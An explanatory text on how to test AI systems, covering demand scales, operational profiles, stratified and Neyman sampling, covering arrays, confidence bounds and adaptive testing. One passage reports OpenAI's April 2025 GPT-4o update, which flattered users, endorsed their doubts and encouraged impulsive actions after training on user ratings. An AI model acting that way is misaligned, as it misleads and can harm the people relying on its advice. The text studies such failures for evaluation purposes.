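μ = *M*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

For mazes, the parameters might be the width, the height, the layout of the walls and the position of the exit. A distribution *p_M* gives how often each instance comes up, which can match nature or favor the instances the tester thinks are important. A system π gives a response *R*(π, μ) to an instance μ. The response may vary between attempts, so the system's performance on the instance is the average response, ψ(π, μ) = E[*R*(π, μ)]. *R* can have several parts, such as whether a robot got out of the maze and whether it hit anything.

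The usual test score is then the sum of *p_M*(μ) × ψ(π, μ) over all the instances. The score changes when *p_M* changes, even if the system stays the same, which is why IBM's program would have looked better on the faces in IJB-A. Burden prefers to report a measure that doesn't depend on *p_M*, such as the size of the largest maze the system can reliably solve. This takes more work, because the tester has to know how size affects difficulty and separate that effect from everything else that makes a maze hard.

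Questions in ordinary language lack the obvious parameters that mazes have. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) supplies parameters by rating each question on 18 scales of demand. Eleven concern abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, five concern branches of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A nineteenth number gives the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75% for an ordinary multiple-choice question with four options.

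The measure of length accounts for a common way of making tests harder, which is to put more steps in each question. Suppose a system gets a simple addition right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. If a question requires ten such additions, the system will get all of them right only about 60% of the time. A tester who looked only at the score might conclude that the system was poor at arithmetic, though each addition was as easy as before.

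The team wrote a description and examples for each level and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o use them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus five people reached after discussing a sample, with an average rank correlation of 0.86.

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues selected the questions whose demand for that knowledge was at least as high as any other demand, nearly 3,800 of the 16,108. They plotted the model's success rate at each level of this demand, fitted an S-shaped curve and read off the level at which the model would succeed half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, that level was 4.3.

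That model answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be unchanged. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the same work, a single model may score above 90% on an easy test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one.

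A tester can also use the ratings to predict results on new questions. If a system's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0), the system will probably fail, because the question needs 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a program, called an assessor, for each of 15 language models. Each assessor took a question's 19 ratings and estimated the chance that its model would answer correctly.

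They scored the assessors by AUROC, the probability that an assessor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The average was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks the assessors had never seen, and 0.75 on new benchmarks, where they put about one pair in four in the wrong order. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for models that reason at length before answering.

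Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will answer a question correctly. This is useful but less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting success for GPT-4o would have been right 71% of the time, the share of questions in the collection that it answered correctly.

The scales work well for finding gaps in a set of tests. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also depended heavily on many other abilities. Three benchmarks on reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Most of the 16,108 questions required no spatial reasoning or understanding of other people's minds. The admissions questions for graduate and business schools were uniformly undemanding, although in 2003 Anderson and Lebiere thought connectionist models were hardly ready to take an admissions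 test for school-leavers.

No set of questions can cover this space evenly. Six levels on each of 18 scales give 6¹⁸, or about 10¹⁴, possible combinations, and 16,108 questions can cover at most one in six billion of them. Many combinations may never occur in practice. For the rest, the method relies on success falling smoothly as demands rise, so it could miss a small patch of unexpected failures between two well-tested points.

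### Regions drawn from records of use

A demand profile describes how hard a question is but not how often people ask it, so a tester also needs an operational profile. In 1993, John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a way to build one. The tester divides use by type of customer, then by type of user, system mode, function and individual operation, estimating shares at each step. If hospitals account for 30% of a medical program's use, pharmacists for 20% of hospital use, and questions about doses for half of what those pharmacists ask, then hospital pharmacists' questions about doses make up 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3% of all use.

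Musa's method suits programs with a fixed list of functions. Users of a language model can type anything, so the tester has to sort records of what they typed. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) did this in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which drew on about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. They defined categories and had a language model assign messages to them, so that no researcher had to read users' conversations. They then compared the model's labels with people's labels on a public set of chats.

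Practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up nearly 80% of use. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. By contrast, Anthropic reported in September 2025 that computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of use on Claude.ai. The companies counted differently, but the gap is wide enough that a tester can't safely use one product's profile to test another.

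Profiles also go out of date. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the share of ChatGPT use devoted to writing fell from 36% to 24%, while the share devoted to looking for information rose from 14% to 24%. If, for illustration, a model failed on 2% of writing requests and 10% of requests for information, failures in these two categories would have risen from 2.1% to 2.9% of all use, with no change in the model.

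An operational profile catches the failures that most users will meet, and it keeps testers from spending all their time on problems that only testers care about. But people stop bringing problems to a system that handles them badly, so problems from the regions with the worst failures may appear less often in the records. When a better model comes out, some of those users return with the same problems, and the old profile gives those problems too little weight. A new product has no records, so its makers have to guess the profile from similar products or a small trial.

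The breadth of the categories also matters. "Practical guidance" could cover both a soup recipe and advice on coming off a medicine. A tester who samples that category in proportion to use will mostly get requests like the recipe, and few like the one about medicine.

### Regions where failure is costly

Suppose a pharmacy's chat assistant receives a million questions. All but 1,000 are about routine matters such as opening hours. The assistant gets 2% of these wrong, and each error costs $5 for a wasted trip. The other 1,000 are about whether it is safe to take two medicines together. The assistant gets 5% of these wrong, and each error costs $10,000 on average. The routine questions produce 19,980 failures costing $99,900, and the questions about medicines produce 50 failures costing $500,000. About one failure in 400 involves medicines, but those failures account for five-sixths of the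 cost.

If *c_i* is the average cost of a failure in region *i*, the expected cost per problem is the sum of *p_i* × *f_i* × *c_i*. Costs are often hard to express in money, but a tester can use even a rough ranking to identify regions that deserve more attention than their share of use suggests.

The tester can find such regions by working backwards from a harm. For example, a patient might take two medicines that react badly. That could happen if the assistant wrongly said they were safe together, so the tester asks what could cause that mistake. The customer might give one medicine's brand name and misspell the other, or mention the first medicine ten messages before asking about the second. This method can find regions that have never appeared in the records, but testers won't work backwards from a harm they haven't thought of or don't take seriously.

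OpenAI made a mistake of the second kind in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

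The update had scored well on the standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the checks that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. The company released the update because of the favourable results and later called that the wrong decision.

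Sampling from real use was not enough to reveal the problem. The trial used real conversations, some of which must have invited flattery, but the users being flattered were also the ones judging the answers. The training had a similar weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. To find the fault, its testers would have needed conversations chosen to elicit sycophantic answers and a scorer who would mark those answers down.

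OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Such use is easy to overlook in a profile because its share is small. Chatterji and colleagues put 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection, but people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so that share amounts to roughly 340 million messages a week. OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and would let behavioural problems block a release even when other results were good.

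Demand scales would not have caught this failure either, because it came from GPT-4o's tendencies rather than a lack of ability. A model needs little ability to tell somebody that stopping their medication is a bad idea, and GPT-4o had more than enough. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which also uses the demand scales, aims to measure tendencies as well as abilities. Testers may therefore have to define a region by what could trigger a bad tendency, such as a user who is plainly hoping for a yes, even when the question is easy.

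### When people's categories miss the errors

All these methods rely on people to choose the categories, and a network's errors may not match them. Burden imagines a version of the chess computer Deep Blue that can beat a world champion but loses to an amateur. A tester who had divided the opponents by strength would wrongly expect the easy region to be safe. Language models have behaved a little like this. Zhou and colleagues note that they may solve very hard college mathematics but make mistakes in basic arithmetic.

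*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) examined a network that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on collapsed lungs already treated with a chest drain and 0.77 on untreated ones, where patients needed detection most. The network had probably learned to look for the drain. The labels recorded only whether a lung had collapsed, so an ordinary test could not measure performance on the two groups separately.

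The region is easy to describe once somebody has thought of chest drains. To find regions that nobody has thought of, researchers have tried letting a program group the errors. One such program, Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022), starts with labelled images and the answers that the network under test gave for them. A second network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. Domino then looks for clusters of images with similar lists that share the same true label and the same kind of answer, which tends to group related mistakes. Because the second network can process text in the same way, Domino can suggest a phrase that describes each cluster.

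The team tested Domino on 1,235 known weak regions, many of them created on purpose. It found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but still missed nearly two-thirds. In an actual test, nobody would know how many were left.

A group's high error rate can also be due to chance. Suppose a network makes errors at random on 10% of 1,000 images, and a program divides the images into 50 groups of 20 without looking at the errors. On average, about two of the groups will have an error rate of 25% or more by chance. A program that uses the errors to form its groups, as Domino does, will find groups that look even more convincing in the same random errors. The tester therefore has to collect new examples that fit the description of a suspicious group and check whether the network fails on those too.

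Human categories have also predicted language models' errors better than the objection would suggest. If a model's errors mostly followed features that no person would think to rate, an assessor that read the whole question should easily beat one that saw only 19 ratings. Zhou and colleagues compared an assessor trained on the ratings with an eight-billion-parameter language model trained to predict success from the text. Both scored 0.84 on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the ratings-based assessor scored 0.81 and the text-based one 0.79. The text-based assessor fell much further behind on new benchmarks, apparently because it had learned quirks of particular tests that were no help elsewhere. Once the ratings existed, training an assessor on them took four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the text-based one took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

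Neither assessor came close to a perfect score. Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the questions or the marking, and some are probably chance, but others may follow a pattern that the scales leave out. A tester can look for such a pattern by grouping only the questions that a model got wrong but, according to the ratings, should have answered easily. Grouping requires recorded failures, so for a region with no examples the tester has to write new problems or have a program search for them.

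## Designing the sample and deciding its size

After listing the regions, a tester decides how many problems to take from each. Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions and can afford to have experts check 1,000 of the answers. It has sorted its records into four regions. The table gives the true failure rates, which the tester doesn't know yet.

| Region | Share of use | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
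|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1% | 52% |
| Unusual | 8% | 5% | 23% |
| Difficult | 1.9% | 20% | 22% |
| Rare | 0.1% | 50% | 3% |

Weighted by use, the overall failure rate is 1.73%.

### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every question in the records has the same chance of selection, and the estimate of the overall failure rate is the fraction of the sample that fails. If the true rate is *f* and the sample has *n* questions, the variance of this estimate is *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*. Its square root, the standard error, measures the typical size of the error. With *f* = 0.0173 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.0173 × 0.9827 / 1,000), or 0.41 percentage points. About 95% of samples will give an estimate within two standard errors of the true rate, between 0.9% and 2.5%.

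That may be precise enough for the overall rate, but the sample will contain only about one rare question. The chance that it contains none is 0.999^1000, or 37%. The system also has a 50% chance of passing any rare question that does come up, so 61% of samples will contain no failure from the rare region.

In a stratified sample, the tester decides in advance how many questions to take from each region and picks them at random within it. If *p_i* is region *i*'s share of use, *n_i* is the number of questions from it and *f̂_i* is the fraction of them that fail, then

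estimate = sum of *p_i* × *f̂_i*

variance = sum of *p_i*² × *f_i*(1 − *f_i*) / *n_i*.

The simplest way to set the numbers is in proportion to use, which here means 900, 80, 19 and 1. This reduces the standard error only from 0.41 to 0.40 points, because proportional stratification removes the variance due to differences between regions but leaves the variance within them. Differences between regions account for only 6% of the variance of a simple random sample in this example, because even the routine region contains both passes and failures that nobody can tell apart beforehand.

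In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the rule that minimises the variance. The number of tests in each region should be proportional to *p_i* × *s_i*, where *s_i* = √(*f_i*(1 − *f_i*)) measures how much results vary within the region and is largest when half the answers fail. The rule moves tests from the routine region to the unusual and difficult ones and reduces the standard error to 0.36 points. A simple random sample would need about 1,280 questions to reach the same standard error.

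But Neyman's rule assigns only four tests to the rare region, which adds only 0.05 points to the overall failure rate. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) warn in *TS-Neyman* that minimising the error of a single average can neglect small groups that matter, and recommend a minimum quota for each group. If the tester sets a quota of 100 and divides the remaining tests by Neyman's rule, the results compare as follows.

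| Design | Routine | Unusual | Difficult | Rare | Standard error (points) | Chance of seeing no rare failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 900 | about 80 | about 19 | about 1 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Proportional | 900 | 80 | 19 | 1 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Neyman | 778 | 152 | 66 | 4 | 0.36 | 6% |
| Neyman with quotas | 670 | 130 | 100 | 100 | 0.39 | almost zero |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.58 | almost zero |

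The design with quotas is the best choice here. Its overall estimate is still slightly more precise than a simple random sample's, and the tester also learns the failure rate in the rare region to within about 10 points. The weights are essential, though, because about 83 of the 1,000 answers will fail, and the unweighted rate of 8.3% is almost five times the true overall rate.

The same rule can take costs into account. It divides by the square root of the cost of checking an answer, so a region where checking costs four times as much as elsewhere should get half as many tests as it otherwise would. The cost of failure matters more. Suppose a rare failure costs the company 1,000 times as much as any other, and the tester wants to estimate the average cost of failures per question. Multiplying each region's *p_i* × *s_i* by the cost of a failure there changes the allocation to 146, 28, 12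 and 814 tests.

Neyman's rule also requires the tester to know how much results vary in each region before running the tests. Testers usually estimate this with a small pilot, but a pilot can make the allocation worse. If the tester tries two routine questions, there is a 98% chance that both will pass, which makes the estimated variation zero. A tester who trusted that estimate would assign no tests to routine questions, which make up 90% of use.

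Morikawa and colleagues simulated this problem with 100,000 items in five regions, whose failure rates ranged from 2% to 35%. One method started with a small pilot, then chose each new item from the region where current estimates showed it would reduce the variance most. Its average squared error was 5 to 79 times that of an allocation based on the true variation, depending on the total number of tests. Dividing the tests equally among the regions produced an error at most 1.5 times that of the same allocation.

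Their own method, TS-Neyman, avoids this by allowing for uncertainty about the variation. Before each test, it randomly draws a plausible value for each region's variation, from a range that is wide when the region has had few tests. It then chooses the next region as if those values were correct. It will sometimes draw a high value for a region with two passes, and so test that region more. In the simulation, its squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal.

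Morikawa and colleagues also tried the methods on a program that classifies online comments, which they divided into five groups by the program's confidence. TS-Neyman's squared error was 7% to 14% lower than that of an equal division, while the method that relied on its pilot did up to 34 times worse than the ideal. So for groups of similar size, a tester without software for methods like TS-Neyman loses little by dividing the tests equally. The loss is greater in the four-region example, where an equal division gives two and a half times the squared error of Neyman's rule.

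Choosing better regions can save far more tests than allocating tests better among them. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) sorted images into ten groups using predictions of whether an image classifier would label them correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labelled images as simple random sampling for the same precision. It saved nothing on DMLab Frames, where the predictions hardly distinguished the classifier's correct answers from its errors.

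Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default because it is never less precise than simple random sampling when the regions are large. In their experiments, Neyman's rule sometimes did worse than simple random sampling because the predictions gave inaccurate estimates of the variation within each region.

Such predictions can also help after a tester has drawn a simple random sample. Suppose a program predicts an average failure rate of 2.0% over all the company's records. On the 1,000 questions that experts checked, it predicted 1.9%, but 1.6% failed. Its prediction for the sample was 0.3 percentage points too high, so the tester subtracts 0.3 from 2.0 and estimates 1.7% for all the records. Statisticians call this a difference estimator.

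### Sampling to find failures

A tester who wants to find faults rather than estimate a failure rate can judge a sample by its chance of containing at least one failure. For *n* random tests, this chance is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, where *f* is the overall failure rate. For a stratified sample, it is 1 − ∏(1 − *f_i*)^*n_i*, where *f_i* is the failure rate in region *i* and *n_i* is the number of tests there.

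With only four tests, a random sample of the company's questions has a 7% chance of containing a failure, while a stratified sample with one test from each region has a 62% chance. But if only routine questions failed, still at a rate of 1%, the random sample would have a 3.6% chance and the stratified sample only 1%, because three of the stratified sample's four tests would go to regions without failures.

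Software engineers argued for years about this comparison, which they called random testing versus partition testing. A 1979 textbook called random testing probably the poorest method. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared the two by simulating programs whose inputs were divided into 25 or 50 regions of random size. Each region had a 2% chance of failing on more than 98% of its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 4.9%. One test per region found failures only slightly more often than the same number of random tests, so random testing could be the better choice if defining the regions took much work.

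Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated Duran and Ntafos's simulation because they found the result hard to believe. With 25 tests, partition testing had a 68% chance of finding a failure and random testing had a 58% chance. On Duran and Ntafos's figures, 32 random tests would match 25 partition tests. When Hamlet and Taylor made random tests less likely to fall in regions with high failure rates, the chances became 71% for partition testing and 48% for random testing. They concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts extra tests where failures are likely.

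Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, showed mathematically that partition testing does well when at least one region contains a high concentration of failures, and badly when the failures lie in regions that get few tests. Partition testing can never do worse than random testing if all the regions are the same size and get the same number of tests.

Real regions are seldom the same size. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) describes a more general result, that proportional allocation never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. It is also the only allocation with this guarantee. With *n_i* = *p_i* × *n*, the chance that a stratified sample misses every failure is the weighted geometric mean of the regions' pass rates, raised to the power *n*. For a random sample, it is the weighted arithmetic mean, raised to the same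 power. A geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, so the stratified sample is never more likely than the random one to miss every failure.

Tests often can't be divided among regions in exact proportion to the regions' sizes. With 20 tests, the rare region's share would be a fiftieth of a test. Chen and colleagues recommend giving every region one test, then repeatedly adding a test to the region with the fewest tests relative to its size. In the example, this gives the four regions 16, 2, 1 and 1 tests, with a 69% chance of finding a failure, compared with 29% for 20 random tests.

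Proportional allocation is the cautious choice for a tester who has no idea where the failures are. Running five tests in each region would give a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only routine questions failed, the chance would be 5%, compared with 17% for random testing. A tester with good reason to suspect the small regions should take that risk.

A large language model is almost certain to fail on something, so finding one failure is seldom useful. Calculating the chance of finding at least one failure is more useful within a single region. Ten questions from the rare region give a 99.9% chance of finding a failure there, while a tester needs about 300 routine questions for a 95% chance of finding a routine one.

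### Covering combinations of features

Regions can also differ in many features at once. Suppose a tester wants to vary ten features, or factors, of a question, such as its language, length and tone, and each has four possible values. There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. The tester can cover every pair of values from different factors with far fewer tests, because each test covers one pair of values for every pair of factors.

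For three factors with two values each, four tests are enough:

| Language | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
| English | Short | Correct |
| English | Long | Faulty |
| Spanish | Short | Faulty |
| Spanish | Long | Correct |

Every combination of language and length, language and spelling, and length and spelling appears once. If the model fails on all long questions with faulty spelling, the second test will reveal it. If it fails only on long Spanish questions with faulty spelling, these four tests will miss it.

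A table like this is a covering array. An array of strength *t* includes every combination of values for any *t* factors, so this one has strength 2. With four values per factor, any two factors have 16 combinations, so an array of strength 2 needs at least 16 rows. Sixteen rows are enough for five factors, but ten factors need somewhat more. Strength 3 requires at least 64 rows, and strength 6 at least 4,096. Finding the smallest array is NP-hard, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, so testers use programs that build arrays close to the minimum.

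The evidence for covering arrays comes from ordinary software. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a study of web server failures in which a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of the failures. Two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. NIST (2016), the US standards institute, reported that nobody had found a failure that needed more than six values. If no failure depends on more than *t* factors, an array of strength *t* includes every combination that can cause one.

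We have less reason to expect a network's failures to depend on only a few values. Programmers write conditions that usually involve a few variables, so a few values are enough to trigger a fault in one. A unit in a network adds up many inputs, and a failure may result from many small influences in the same direction. Suppose that each of the ten factors has one awkward value, and that the model fails only when at least eight of them take it. This happens in 436 of the 1,048,576 combinations. An array that covers every combination of values for any six factors could miss all 436.

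An image classifier can change its label when thousands of pixels change at once, even if the overall change is too small for a person to notice, so verifiers try to rule out such changes. Testers, however, would normally build a covering array from broader features than pixels, and failures may depend on only two or three of those. Face classifiers, for example, did worst on darker-skinned women. The studies of web servers and similar programs cannot establish whether neural network failures generally depend on so few features.

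The chosen factors also don't fully describe a question. Two long Spanish questions with faulty spelling may differ in many other ways, and the model may answer only one of them correctly, so one correct answer is little evidence about the combination. A covering array is still useful for varying the questions within a region. The tester could use one to make sure that the 100 rare questions include every pair of values, then add some random combinations to look for failures that the pairs don't explain. The failure rate on the array is not an estimate of the rate in use, because the array gives common and uncommon combinations roughly equal weight.

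### What a given number of tests can show

Suppose that all *n* tests in a random sample pass. If the true failure rate were *f*, this would happen with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *f* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 100 passes, the bound is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. Showing that a region's failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

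Even if the system passed all four rare questions in Neyman's allocation, the exact upper bound on its failure rate for such questions would be 53%, so the tester could not rule out the true rate of 50%.

Chen and colleagues show that the same bound is safe for the overall failure rate if the tests come from a proportional stratified sample. It isn't safe for other allocations. If 900 of 1,000 tests came from the rare region, at most 100 came from the routine one, and passing all of those would only put its failure rate below about 3%. The tests must also be new to the developers. If they keep changing the model until it passes a particular set of 300 questions, those passes are no longer evidence of a failure rate below 1%. Similarly, Hamlet and Taylor point out that tests targeting a suspected fault lose their significance once somebody has fixed it.

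When some tests fail, the textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works badly for small samples. If ten tests out of ten pass, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. Its limits are

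(*f̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*f̂*(1 − *f̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* = 1.96 and *f̂* is the observed rate. After ten passes, it runs from 0% to 28%.

Samples this small are common when each test is a long task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that this Anthropic model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

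The Wilson interval for the completion rate is 11% to 60% for 3 completions in 10 attempts, and 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so it is better to test the difference directly. By Fisher's exact test, if nine completions fell at random among the 20 attempts, a gap at least this large would arise 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts by each version.

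The newer version is probably better, but the evidence for that comes from a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed before. Counting steps gives more information about each attempt than recording only success or failure. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. However, the 32 steps are not independent tests, because a model that gets stuck on one may never reach those that depend on it.

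### When test results depend on one another

The formulas so far assume that the results are independent. Suppose the 100 difficult questions come from ten customers who asked ten each. If the model misunderstands a customer's situation, it may get several of that customer's questions wrong, so the sample contains less information than 100 unrelated questions would.

Sampling questions in groups of *m* multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* measures how similar the results are within a group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the questions always pass or fail together. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 100 questions give only as much information as about 27 independent ones. The standard error for the difficult region rises from 4.0 points to 7.7.

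Repeated runs on the same problem also form a group. A tester who runs ten problems 100 times each will know the failure rate on those ten very precisely, but will still have only ten problems from which to judge the rest. For estimating an overall failure rate, a new problem is better than another run of an old one if it takes no more resources.

Testers can also estimate such errors by resampling. A program draws problems at random from the test, allowing repeats, and then draws runs of each chosen problem in the same way. It recalculates the score and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores forms a 95% confidence interval. AISI used 1,000 resamples to estimate the length of cyber task that each model could complete 80% of the time, with length measured by the time an expert would need.

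Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every run. Even if those six were a random sample of all long cyber tasks, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate across such tasks would be 39%, using the exact form of the rule of three. More runs of the same six would not lower that bound. AISI's intervals for the latest models extend very far upward because the tests contain too few tasks that those models fail.

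### Choosing questions to suit the system

A question that every system answers correctly does nothing to separate them, and neither does one that they all fail. Item response theory, which educational researchers developed for examinations, uses this to choose more informative questions. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates abler systems from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the answers of many systems, and then use them to estimate the ability of a new one. Zhou and colleagues' ability scores also come from an S-shaped curve, but their difficulty levels come from ratings of what each question demands.

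The information that a question provides about ability is *a*² × *P*(1 − *P*). For a system with *θ* = 1 and questions with *a* = 1, a question of difficulty 1 provides 0.25 units. A question of difficulty −3, which the system has a 98% chance of answering correctly, provides only 0.018. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so reducing it to 0.4 takes 25 questions of difficulty 1 or about 350 of difficulty −3.

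An adaptive test starts with a rough guess at the system's ability. After each answer, it updates the estimate and picks the unused question that provides the most information at that level. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, their adaptive test gave more valid and less variable results with one-fiftieth as many questions.

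This saving depends on roughly the same questions being hard for the new system as for the systems that researchers used to estimate the difficulties. If a model can solve college mathematics but sometimes gets basic arithmetic wrong, a single ability score will hide those errors, and an adaptive test may never include a basic question. The company's model answers 99% of routine questions correctly, so an adaptive test would mostly skip them, even though they produce 52% of the failures that customers meet. An adaptive test can rank models by ability with few questions, but the company still needs a stratified sample to measure how often its own model fails.

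## Searching for the regions where the system fails

An adaptive test uses each answer to choose the next question that will reveal most about a system's ability. A tester can use answers in the same way to look for failures. If the company's model gives a wrong answer about a refund, the tester asks about a different product, then writes a longer message, and follows whichever change makes the answers worse. This search can find failures that an ordinary random sample would probably miss, but the tester no longer knows how likely each case was to be chosen, which is the information used to estimate a failure rate from a sample.

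### Searching a model's settings

Researchers developed several of these searches for cognitive models, which are programs that imitate how people remember, react or learn. Such a model usually has a few settings, such as how active a memory must be before the model can recall it. Modellers call these settings parameters, but they choose them themselves, unlike connection strengths, which training adjusts. A modeller keeps the task fixed and varies the settings to see where the model stops behaving like a person. Somebody testing a finished system instead keeps the settings fixed and varies the problems.

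In *Combinatorics Meets Processing Power*, Gluck, Scheutz and colleagues (2007) drew this distinction and said that their own work had mostly explored settings. Their ACT-R model simulated how tired people do mental arithmetic, and they ran it 50 times at each of 1.78 million combinations of four settings. The runs took about 96,000 hours of processor time. A military computing cluster completed them in 205 hours, but the team's own computers would have needed ten years or more.

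Adaptive mesh refinement reduces the work by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly between nearby settings and adding runs only where this turns out to be false. Best, Furjanic and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mesh Refinement for Efficient Exploration of Cognitive Architectures and Cognitive Models*, tried it on three ACT-R models. The simplest learns to pair 20 nouns with digits. For a memory with activation *A*,

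recall time = *F* × e^(−*A*)

chance of recall = 1 / (1 + e^((*τ* − *A*)/*s*)),

where *F* scales the recall time, *τ* is the threshold for recall and *s* is the amount of noise. The team kept *s* at 0.5 and varied the other two, with 19 values of *F* and 13 of *τ*, or 247 combinations.

The program treats the grid as one rectangle and runs the model at its four corners. Suppose the recall times there are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 seconds. If recall time changes evenly across the rectangle, it should be 1.1 seconds at the centre, so the program runs the model there to check. With a tolerance of 5%, a result of 1.12 seconds is close enough, and the program fills in the rest of the rectangle by interpolation. If the result is 1.4 seconds, it cuts the rectangle into four and repeats the procedure in each part. With *n* settings, each box has 2^*n* corners and splits into 2^*n* smaller boxes.

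Best and colleagues concluded that about 1% of the runs in a full sweep could be enough. To measure the loss of accuracy, they ran each model 100 times at every combination and compared one half of the runs with the other, which showed how much the results varied by chance. The table gives the error of adaptive mesh refinement as a multiple of that chance error.

| Model | Combinations | Runs in a full sweep | Error with about 1% of the runs | Error with about 10% |
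|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning word and digit pairs | 247 | 12,350 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Reacting to a signal | 56,511 | 2,825,550 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Mental arithmetic | 129,600 | 6,480,000 | 5.3 | 1.7 |

Whether 1% is enough therefore depends on the purpose. For the word and digit pairs, 132 runs gave a map with the right general shape. Recall time rose steadily with *F* when the threshold was low. A high threshold shortened recall time because the model recalled only its most active memories or ended the attempt sooner. For the arithmetic model, which had seven settings with only about six values each, the program hardly got beyond the first corners.

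The saving is also hard to predict. In *Cognitive Model Exploration and Optimization*, Moore (2010) used adaptive mesh refinement on a reaction-time model with a tolerance of 5%, and it ran most of the combinations. It took 4.2 times as long as a full sweep because each new box had to be queued on a shared cluster. Moore's alternative program, Cell, runs the model at random points in each box and fits a flat surface to the results. When a box has enough points, Cell splits it along its longest side. If the modeller supplies human data, Cell concentrates on the boxes where the model fits them best. It needed about a hundredth as many runs and found settings that fitted the human data about as well as those from adaptive mesh refinement, but its estimates for the rest of the space were unreliable.

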